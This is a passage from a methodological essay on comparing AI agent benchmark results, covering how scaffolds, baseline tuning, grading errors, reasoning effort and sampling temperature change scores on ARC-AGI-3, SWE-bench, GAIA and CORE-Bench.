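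Supporters of equal conditions can reply that no scaffold has to be neutral. The claim "model A beat model B in Terminus-2" is true even if Terminus-2 suits model A. Zhu and colleagues take this view and require evaluators to name the scaffold and limit their claim to it. This reply is enough to defend careful authors, but readers want to know which model is better in general, and they can't learn that from results in one shared scaffold.

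### The argument for best effort

The other standard is best effort, where each system runs the way its makers intend. Its supporters reason as follows.

1. People use complete agent systems, usually in a setup that the developer recommends.
2. The developer knows the system best and has good reason to find the setup in which it works well.
3. The developer's setup therefore gives the best estimate of what users can get from the system.
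4. If the tasks, grader and outside limits are the same for everyone, comparing these estimates shows which system is better.

The main weakness is that systems rarely get equal tuning. A company that spends months tuning an agent for a benchmark may beat a better system whose makers spent a week on it. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2018) tested variants of GANs, a family of image generators, and found that most reached similar scores with enough tuning and restarts. Some of the published advances may therefore have come from more tuning.

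A developer may test its model in a scaffold that customers can't get, as Google did when it ran Gemini 3.5 Flash in an internal version of Antigravity. A high score then shows what the developer can achieve with the model, which may be more than a customer can.

A best-effort comparison is most convincing when an agent's special setup is an ordinary part of the product and helps on many kinds of task. It is less convincing when the scaffold was written for one benchmark, because such a scaffold can contain its developers' knowledge of how to solve the tasks. Tables seldom show which kind of setup an agent used.

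### GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-3

In November 2026, the two standards gave different winners on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs it, had about 500 members of the public play. For each level, the foundation set the human baseline at the median number of actions among the players who finished. An agent's score measures how efficiently it uses its actions compared with that baseline. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a score of 100 percent means the agent finished every level at least as efficiently as the baseline.

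ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* allows two scaffolds. The standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it selects. The second, the Provider Adapter, uses the model developer's own features for managing long conversations. For OpenAI's models, the adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the conversation when it grows too long.

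ARC Prize began reporting both scores in September 2026, after a public disagreement with OpenAI. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent in the official tests. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes part of the low score to the scaffold. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before they act and to keep that reasoning in the conversation. The official scaffold discarded the reasoning and cut off old parts of the conversation, so the model had trouble learning as it played. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old parts of the conversation, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

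According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize answered that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. OpenAI and ARC Prize also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If it had, the official scaffold put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage unrelated to their ability to solve puzzles.

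OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree mainly about what counts as part of the system being tested. OpenAI considers the ability to return to earlier reasoning part of how the model works. ARC Prize treats it as external in its standard test, where a model has to decide for itself what to write down. Both positions are reasonable, and more test runs would not settle which is right.

Since September, ARC Prize has published enough scores to compare the two approaches. The standard scores below for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the foundation's December results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores for the older GPT-6 Astra.

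| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 (presumed) | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 | 47.7 |

The adapter score for Fable 5.2 is an inference. ARC Prize's *Results*, an overview of scores on its benchmarks, lists the model at 97.72 percent without naming the scaffold. The inference is based on the figure being far above the model's standard score and in the same column as the adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The standard score is also in some doubt, because the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave it as 79 percent in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* in November. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard scaffold by 8.7 or 10.9 points, depending on which standard score is used.

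Fable 5.2 wins clearly under equal conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra leads by about two points when each model uses its developer's own features, but that lead is weak evidence because ARC Prize uses a single run and scores this close to 100 leave little room to separate the models. The adapter scores are still useful for judging the complete systems, because they show that all four models can play these games very efficiently when they keep their earlier work. The standard scores would not have shown this.

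A table that mixes scaffold types could exaggerate either model's advantage. Comparing the adapter score of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with Fable 5.2's standard score would put Astra ahead by 18.8 points. Comparing Astra's standard score with Fable 5.2's adapter score would put Fable 5.2 ahead by 27.4 points. Neither gap appears when both models run in the same type of scaffold.

Many reports made such a comparison when GPT-6 Astra came out, putting its 99.9 percent next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard scaffold, and admits that the outlet had published the comparison without this caveat. With the standard scaffold for both models, the improvement was still large, at about 55 points rather than 92.

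OpenAI's table has the same problem, because the 30.2 percent it lists for Claude Opus 5 comes from the standard scaffold. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the foundation tested Opus 5 only at high reasoning effort because the testing window was short. GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8 percent in the standard scaffold at its own "high" setting. In this comparison, the closest available, Astra leads by about 25 points, compared with nearly 70 in OpenAI's table.

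Even ARC Prize's overview lists scores from both scaffolds in one column. It shows Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 with their July scores, which predate the foundation's adapter results, alongside newer models with adapter scores. A reader has to look elsewhere to learn that the conditions changed.

The effect of the scaffold also depends on reasoning effort. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels. Its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent in the standard scaffold and from 96.7 to 99.9 percent in the adapter. The adapter's lead was 80.5 points at low effort and 35.9 points at maximum effort. An evaluator who promises equal conditions must therefore also choose an effort level, and that choice can more than double the adapter's measured benefit.

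ARC Prize caps spending on an evaluation run at $10,000, but each of the 12 GPT-6 Astra results cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791. The adapter run cost less than the other run at every effort level, so a larger budget can't explain its higher score.

The adapter is a modest form of best effort because it adds general features for handling long conversations. Zeng and colleagues went much further with Schema, a scaffold they wrote for games such as those in ARC-AGI-3. In Schema, a model writes each game's rules as a computer program, checks the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games with Schema, far more than in OpenAI's setup.

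Some of Schema's gain came from how Zeng and colleagues ran the test. They reran any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the second run used a higher effort level. Schema's top score of 98.98 percent came from two models, with Claude Fable 5 replaying games that Claude Opus 4.8 had done badly on. These results are fair for a complete system that is allowed to retry, but comparing them with scores from a single attempt would be misleading. They also provide little evidence about which model is better.

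### Undertuned baselines and the case for copying

The strongest argument for copying scores is that baselines should get a best effort too. Even honest researchers are likely to spend more time improving their own system than tuning someone else's. If they do, their rerun will underestimate the baseline, and the score published by its developer will be closer to what the baseline can do.

Older machine-learning research supports this argument's point about neglected baselines. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) examined recurrent neural networks, which read text in sequence. Earlier papers had reported that several newer designs performed better than the LSTM, a design from 1997, but those papers used different code, and the researchers had limited computing power for tuning.

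Melis and colleagues ran a large automated search for good settings for the LSTM, an older design, and for two newer designs. The LSTM then performed best. It had looked worse before largely because nobody had tuned it properly. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, the newer designs had published error measures of 65.4 and 62.4, where lower is better, and the retuned LSTM reached 58.3.

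Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach found a similar pattern in software that recommends products or films. For *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), they tried to reproduce 18 neural-network methods from leading conferences and succeeded with seven. When they tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, these often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

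These studies show the risk of rerunning baselines, but copying scores is also risky, because later papers can repeat a score from a poorly tuned baseline. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) found that many papers over five years had relied on poor baseline results for MovieLens 10M, a widely used set of film ratings. With careful setup, a basic method from before that period beat every newer method's published score. Baseline results were much stronger for the Netflix Prize, a public contest whose large reward had led many teams to get the most out of simple methods.

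The origin of a copied score matters. The argument for copying works if the score comes from the system's developer, or from a contest in which many people tried to improve it. It fails if the score comes from an earlier paper that ran the system as a competing baseline, because those researchers had the same reasons to neglect it as anyone who reruns it today.

An alternative is to give every system the same amount of tuning, as Melis and colleagues tried to do. This answers the objections to both standards, since each system gets a setup that suits it and no system gains an advantage from extra tuning. But tuning takes many runs, and a single run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost at least $17,000, so few authors could afford to tune several such baselines.

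Copying a developer's score is often reasonable for complete agent systems, and it can be fairer than a hasty rerun, but the tasks, grader and external limits still have to match. For example, the ARC-AGI-3 scores of Frieder and the team Tufa Labs don't show whose system was better. Frieder's 75.56 percent comes from the public leaderboard. Tufa Labs won the Kaggle contest with 72.56 percent, according to Faisal, and ARC Prize uses a separate private set of tasks for the final ranking.

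The argument for copying fails for claims about a model because the score also depends on the developer's skill at building scaffolds. The better the developer has tuned its setup, the less we can learn from the score about the model alone. OpenAI's success with the adapter is a good reason to use it with OpenAI's models, but it doesn't justify comparing an adapter score with another model's standard score and attributing the gap to the models.

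Claims about a single component need even more control. *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*, by Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for agents, reports 99.95 percent for Claude Opus 5 in its own scaffold. It compares this with ARC Prize's 30.16 percent for the same model and credits the gap to the scaffold. Most of the gap probably comes from the scaffold, given what other scaffolds have achieved. But outsiders can't freely run the games that ARC Prize uses for its verified scores, so Strands Agents presumably used the public ones. The choice of games alone can affect the score, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the others. The effort level may also have differed.

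To measure the scaffold's contribution, Strands Agents would have to run Opus 5 on the same games at the same effort in a plain scaffold. To test whether one feature, such as memory, is responsible, it would need another run with only that feature removed. A published score can replace either run only if the rest of its configuration is the same.

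## How much the scaffold changes the score

In CAIS's reruns of SWE-bench Pro, moving from Terminus-2 to Codex CLI added 14.7 points to GPT-5.4 nano's score but only 4.2 to the full GPT-5.4's. Other researchers who kept the model fixed and changed the scaffold have measured differences ranging from almost zero to more than 30 points. The size of the difference depends on what each scaffold does during a run and on which models, scaffolds and tasks the researchers chose.

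### How a scaffold affects a run

A model keeps no memory of earlier calls, so at each step it has only the text that the scaffold sends. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this text as the part of the run's record that the scaffold selects for the model. Two scaffolds that build different texts from the same record can lead the same model to different actions.

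The text a scaffold gives the model begins with instructions and tool descriptions, and their length varies widely. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in the open-source scaffold OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Some scaffolds also add a plan that the model wrote earlier. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold whose parts they could change one at a time and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that people have checked. Removing the plan cut the success rate of Nemotron-3 30B, a small model, from 25.2 to 13.6 percent. The 550B version did about equally well with and without the plan.

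The tools a scaffold provides also affect the score. Claude Code and OpenCode have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, while mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line. When Fan and colleagues removed every tool except the command line, Nemotron-3 30B's score fell from 25.2 to 10.2 percent and Mistral-Medium-3.5's from 68.6 to 45.4 percent, but Nemotron-3 550B's rose from 65.8 to 69.4 percent. Nemotron-3 30B kept calling the removed tools, and 66 percent of its command-line-only runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended after such calls.

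When a command fails, the scaffold can pass the raw error to the model, rewrite it more clearly, retry the command or end the run. Fan and colleagues' scaffold returns tool errors to the model as text, so that one bad call doesn't end the run. If a scaffold doesn't retry, a brief network fault can make the agent fail a task.

Long runs can also fill the context window, the maximum amount of text a model accepts. Fan and colleagues compared runs that stopped at that point with runs in which the scaffold shortened old tool results, summarized them or did both. With a window of 32,000 tokens, 78.7 percent of the unmanaged runs on SWE-bench Verified overflowed, and managing the context raised the success rate by an average of 35.7 points. With 128,000 tokens, only 8.7 percent overflowed and the gain shrank to 2.7 points. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) used an even smaller window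 of 20,480 tokens. Shortening old tool results and stepping in when work stalled raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

Some scaffolds check the work before the model submits it. Fan and colleagues' scaffold checks for syntax errors and undefined names after each edit to a Python file and adds what it finds to the tool result. Other scaffolds prompt the model to review each step. This review can catch a fix that breaks another feature and would therefore fail the pass-to-pass tests.

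Scaffolds also differ in how a run ends. *Pairing Matters* (2026) distinguishes scaffolds in which the model directs the loop from fixed pipelines, which control the order of the stages and the end of the run. If a response reaches the maximum length, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. In Liu and Han's tests with the model Qwen3.8-27B, 34 OpenCode attempts on one set of tasks ended at this limit, and 33 of them failed.

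### What the SWE-bench leaderboard shows

Public leaderboards give a rough idea of the combined effect of these differences in practice. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identified the model and scaffold behind each entry on the SWE-bench leaderboard, without running any models. Only 61 of the 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified had a single usable model label. These 61 covered 34 scaffolds and 30 models in 55 combinations, about 5 percent of the 1,020 possible.

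Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's highest and lowest scores was 15.6 points, or 78 tasks. For the same scaffold with different models, the median gap was 12.0 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the widest gap, from 168 to 317 solved tasks across nine scaffolds, or 29.8 points. The top thirty submissions on the leaderboard span only 8.8 points.

Some of this spread would exist even if the scaffold stayed the same. Five combinations of model and scaffold had more than one submission, and the scores within each combination differed by 13 to 116 tasks, with a median of 27 (5.4 points). In the most extreme case, three submissions of EPAM's AI/Run scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. The developers had probably changed the scaffold between submissions without renaming it. An author who copies a score should therefore also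 copy the scaffold's version or date.

When Liu and colleagues estimated separate effects for models and scaffolds, the model effects had the wider range, at 47.9 points compared with 37.6. The two medians do not show that scaffolds matter more than models. The gap between the best and worst score tends to widen as more scaffolds are compared, so the medians depend partly on how many combinations people submitted. Teams also chose their model and scaffold together, and a team with more time may have improved its scaffold more.

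That estimate is fragile because it uses 20 combinations to fit 16 free quantities, so it would match the data closely almost regardless of whether model and scaffold effects are additive. Liu and colleagues present their results as associations and say that a controlled experiment would be needed to show causation.

### Three models in three scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled experiment of this kind in May 2026. They tested GPT-5.4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They ran each of the nine combinations twice, with at most 50 steps per task.

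The "minimal" scaffold sends the whole history and raw error messages, and never retries a failed tool call or checks the work. The "improved" scaffold summarizes old steps, retrieves relevant ones, offers fewer tools and retries after temporary faults. The "full" scaffold adds a self-check at every step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state. The table shows average success rates in percent and variances in squared percentage points.

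| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 55.0 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 58.5 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 63.5 | 65.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across scaffolds | 12.17 | 29.56 | 13.72 | |

Let B(M, H) be the score of model M in scaffold H. Zhang and colleagues define two variances:

- HV(M) = Var_H[B(M, H)], the variance of one model's scores across scaffolds
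- MV(H) = Var_M[B(M, H)], the variance of the models' scores in one scaffold

A variance is the average squared distance from the mean. GPT-5.4's mean is 59.0, so its HV is (4.0² + 0.5² + 4.5²) / 3 = 12.17. The average HV is 18.48 and the average MV is 2.37, which gives a ratio of 7.8.

Changing the scaffold can also change the order of the models. Three pairs of models and three pairs of scaffolds give nine cases where the order of two models could reverse, and it did in six. For example, GPT-5.4 beats GLM-5.1 by 2.5 points in the minimal scaffold and loses by 2.0 points in the full one.

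Both HV and MV include effects that are specific to one combination of model and scaffold. Zhang and colleagues also give a formula that separates these effects:

Var(B) = Var_M[mean of B over scaffolds] + Var_H[mean of B over models] + interaction

For the grid above, the three terms are 0.56, 16.67 and 1.81. So differences between the scaffolds' averages make up about 88 percent of the total variance, and differences between the models' averages make up 3 percent.

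These figures depend heavily on what Zhang and colleagues chose to compare. They picked the three models because their scores on a public coding leaderboard were almost equal (44.6 to 45.4), but they designed the scaffolds to be very different. Without the minimal scaffold, the ratio falls from 7.8 to 3.3. If the grid had included a fourth model that scored ten points below GPT-5.4 with every scaffold, the ratio would have been about 1. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar ability, and they acknowledge that the leaderboard scores they used to judge similarity also depend on scaffolds.

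The two runs give ratios of 8.7 and 6.8, so the large scaffold effect does not come from one lucky run. The reversals are less certain. Three of the six involve a lead of 0.5 points, or one success in 200 attempts. The first run alone has only three reversals, because two of the pairs tie in one scaffold. A different sample of 100 tasks could change the order again. The experiment is good evidence that the full scaffold beats the minimal one, by 8.5 to 13.0 points, but weak evidence about which model is best in each scaffold.

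The comparison also can't show which scaffold change was responsible for the difference in scores, since several were made at once. The logs contain some clues. With the improved scaffold, the models produced fewer malformed outputs and repeated less of their exploration. The full scaffold's checks caught failed edits and fixes that would have broken other features.

### Similar scores on Terminal-Bench Pro

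*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, found much smaller differences in success rates. Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench, with one attempt per task. They measured token use for each combination of model and scaffold by dividing all the tokens it used, including those used on failed tasks, by the number of tasks it solved.

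| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus, success rate | MiniMax M2.5, success rate | Qwen, tokens per solved task | MiniMax, tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

For each model, the success rates differ by at most 8 points, or four tasks. The 95 percent interval for the largest difference runs from 0 to 18 points. The counts are also slightly uncertain, because the paper's failure breakdown lists up to two fewer solved tasks per combination than its success rates imply.

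OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but part of this gap may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. Goose's figure works out to about 13,500 tokens per task, or 750 per turn over an average of 18 turns. An agent normally resends its instructions and the growing conversation at every turn, so the real number should be much higher. Vats and Golev took Goose's totals from a field that doesn't separate input from output, and they mention accounting as a possible cause of the gap. OpenCode used only 1.4 to 1.8 times as many tokens as OpenHands-SDK, which reports them in the same format.

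Other researchers found smaller differences in cost and token use. Liu and Han calculated from each model's list prices that the most expensive scaffold cost between 1.03 and 4 times as much per attempt as the cheapest. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in another scaffold, Pi, while GLM-5.3 used nearly the same number in every scaffold.

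The scaffolds on Terminal-Bench Pro also failed in different ways, and the pattern was similar for both models. Goose often stopped when it got stuck. OpenHands-SDK more often submitted wrong solutions or ran out of turns, while OpenCode never submitted a wrong solution but often ran out of time. This is partly because Goose and OpenHands-SDK were limited to 40 turns and OpenCode had no turn limit. On tasks that involved writing a new program, OpenHands-SDK solved 69 percent and the other two solved 38 percent each, though each scaffold made only 16 attempts. Scaffolds with almost the same average can therefore be good at different tasks.

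### Large differences on GAIA

GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants. Its questions often require searching the web, reading files and combining several facts. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from the two easier of GAIA's three levels. Starace planned three attempts at each question for every pairing of model and scaffold. Of these 6,255 attempts, 5,907 finished without a technical error. Starace published the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting the data.

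The first scaffold, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model takes turns writing a plan, carrying it out and judging the answer. In planner-then-executor, it writes a plan once and then follows it. The table shows success rates in percent on level 2, the harder of the two levels, excluding attempts ended by a technical fault. The last column shows the gap if those attempts count as failures.

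| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap in points | Gap with faults as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

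The fault affected only the Claude models. Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own software library could not read, which ended 314 attempts, all in the two planning scaffolds. Starace's headline figure of 28 points for Opus 4.7 leaves these attempts out. Excluding them is fair only if the affected questions were about as hard as the rest, which is doubtful because the fault tended to occur after the software had removed earlier web links from a long conversation, and long conversations often mean hard questions. The real gap could therefore be well below 28 points, but is unlikely to be below 14.

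ReAct had a full web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had web search and a text editor, so the gap between ReAct and the others reflects both the tools and the way the work is organized. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools. Opus 4.7's scores in those two differed by 1.3 points, but Haiku 4.5 scored 26.2 points higher in Planner-Actor-Rater, and Gemini scored 10.9 points higher in planner-then-executor.

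Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models, this was true on level 1, where the gaps, excluding the faulty attempts, were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on level 2, Opus had the largest gap of all. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the scaffold affected all five models equally, whether or not the faulty attempts were counted.

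The choice of scaffold could decide which model scores highest. On level 2, GPT-5.5 leads in ReAct, Opus 4.7 in Planner-Actor-Rater and Gemini in planner-then-executor. Opus loses its lead if the faulty attempts count as failures. GPT-5.5 and Gemini had no faulty attempts, and which of them scores higher still depends on the scaffold.

### Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers. The agent receives a paper's code and data, has to get the code running and then answers questions about the results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran every model in CORE-Agent, a scaffold it built to compare models under equal conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent, lower than the older Opus 4.1, which scored 51 percent.

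In December 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. The team spent three days checking this and published the results in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 | +36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 | +18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 | +14 |
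| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | about 41 | nearly −10 |

The older Opus model leads the newer one by 9 points in CORE-Agent but trails it by more than 35 in Claude Code. Anyone who relied on the original leaderboard would have concluded that Anthropic's newer model was worse at this kind of work.

Carlini had also found errors in the grading. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range based on those runs. If all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, and a tiny rounding difference could make a correct answer fail. Other questions had more than one valid interpretation. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand, marked eight more tasks as correct, and removed another task because its dataset was no longer online. The score rose from 78 to 95 percent, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

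The errors had attracted little attention because the best agents solved only about 20 percent of the tasks when the team built the benchmark, so there were few correct answers for a strict grader to reject.

The scaffold therefore accounts for 36 points of the rise from 42 to 95 percent, and the corrected grading accounts for the other 17. The announcement gives a regraded score only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, so a table that put this 95 next to Opus 4.1's 51 would compare scores from different scaffolds and grading rules.

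The team suggested two explanations for the scaffold's effect. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models but hold back stronger ones. Neither explains why Sonnet 4 gained 14 points in Claude Code. It came before the 4.5 models, and it had the lowest score in CORE-Agent, so the detailed instructions should have helped it most. The announcement gives no margins of error, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance, though a 36-point change is hard to explain that way.

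### Why one correction does not fit every model

If Claude Code had raised every model's score by the same amount, readers could simply add that amount to any score from CORE-Agent. They can't, because model and scaffold interact, which means that the effect of a scaffold depends on the model. A score can be written as a sum of four parts:

score(m, s) = μ + a(m) + b(s) + g(m, s)

Here μ is the overall average, a(m) is how much better or worse model m does in general, b(s) is the general effect of scaffold s, and g(m, s) is the interaction, or the effect specific to that combination. If g were always zero, an author could convert any copied score by adding b for the new scaffold and subtracting b for the old one. Otherwise, the conversion also depends on g for that model in both scaffolds. To find that out, an author would have to run the model in the new scaffold, and would then no longer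 need the copied score.

Correcting one model's score by the change another model showed between scaffolds can produce very large errors. Opus 4.1 lost nearly 10 points when it moved to Claude Code. The same correction would predict a score of about 32 percent for Opus 4.5, but it scored 78 percent.

Even a correction that is right on average can put the wrong model first. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, moving from the minimal to the full scaffold added exactly 10 points on average. Adding 10 points to each model's minimal-scaffold score predicts 65.0 for GPT-5.4, 62.5 for GLM-5.1 and 62.0 for Kimi K2.6. The actual scores were 63.5, 65.5 and 60.5. No prediction is off by more than 3 points, but GPT-5.4 was predicted to come first and GLM-5.1 actually did.

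Liu and colleagues found interactions on the SWE-bench leaderboard too. EPAM's scaffold solved 95 more tasks than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more with Claude 4 Sonnet. The interaction is the difference between these leads, 44 tasks. Six of the nine interactions they tested were statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. In two of these cases, the scaffold that did better with one model did worse with another. They conclude that no fixed correction for scaffolds could turn these submissions into a ranking of models.

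Training is one likely source of interaction between model and scaffold. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models trained on recorded runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while the original models varied far less. Technical details of a scaffold can also affect some models more than others. For example, OpenCode's handling of overlong responses matters only for models that often write them.

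### Why some effects are large and others small

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs unchanged, a control that most comparisons lack. Repeating a run changed the outcome on a median of 13 percent of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Changing the scaffold also gave a different outcome on 13 percent, and changing the model did so on 26 percent. Averaged over the seven models, the scaffolds' scores on these tasks differed by at most 1.5 points.

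For some models, scores still differed a lot between scaffolds. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the 445 easier tasks that Liu and Han could score. Responses that reached the length limit probably explain part of this gap, but raising the limit did not produce a statistically significant improvement. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks and by less than 2 points on the others.

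The average differences are small partly because all three scaffolds are mature products. Zhang and colleagues found larger effects, which is unsurprising because they deliberately left useful features out of their minimal scaffold. They also collected gaps for single models from other sources, including 11 and 15 points from Epoch AI and nearly 48 points on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They propose a disclosure form, called a Harness Card, to show readers what differed. A scaffold that does not work properly with a benchmark can produce an even larger gap. Liu and Han cite a test by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a complete one.

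A simple scaffold can still score well, however. On the easier tasks, mini-SWE-agent, which has only a command line and never shortens the history as a whole, came within 0.2 points of Claude Code on average across four models. Liu and Han allowed up to 300 steps per task, compared with Zhang and colleagues' 50, and generous limits give an inefficient scaffold more room to finish. Fan and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since managing the context helped far more with a small window than with a large one.

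How much the scaffold matters also depends on which models are compared. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The scaffold explained only 0.3 percent of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, while the model explained 2.7 percent and the task 32 percent. Zhang and colleagues reported a larger share for the scaffold, but they measured the variance of average scores. On the scale of single attempts, the differences between their scaffolds would explain only about 0.7 percent. The two studies still disagree about whether the model or the scaffold matters more. Zhang and colleagues compared very similar models in very different scaffolds, while the models in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* differed more from one another than the scaffolds did.

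The effect also varies with the task. Mistral-Medium-3.5 did 23.2 points worse on SWE-bench Verified when it had only a command line, but 6.7 points better on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it already used the command line for most of its work. Liu and Han found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores on a set of spreadsheet tasks differed by at most 2 points across scaffolds. On GAIA, by contrast, the scaffolds gave the models different ways to use the web, and many questions depend on finding the right page.

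Many comparisons include too few tasks to detect a moderate effect. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks and one run per scaffold would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points 80 percent of the time. Vats and Golev used 50 tasks, so their results are compatible both with no scaffold effect and with one that would change the order of most leaderboards.

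Even a larger test can mislead if it is run only once. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. With the two runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. Someone who had done only the second run would have reported that OpenCode was the better scaffold.

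## Temperature, reasoning effort and number of attempts

Repeating a test without changing anything can give different scores, as Liu and Han found with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The differences begin with how a model picks each piece of text, which testers can influence through sampling settings. Testers can also change a score by letting the model think longer or giving it several attempts at each task.

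### How temperature affects a run

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns every possible token a number, the logit, and the sampling software turns the logits into probabilities. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature:

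p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with logits 2 and 1. The first has a 73 percent chance at temperature 1, 88 percent at 0.5 and 62 percent at 2. At temperature zero the formula no longer works, so the software takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. Two related settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p.

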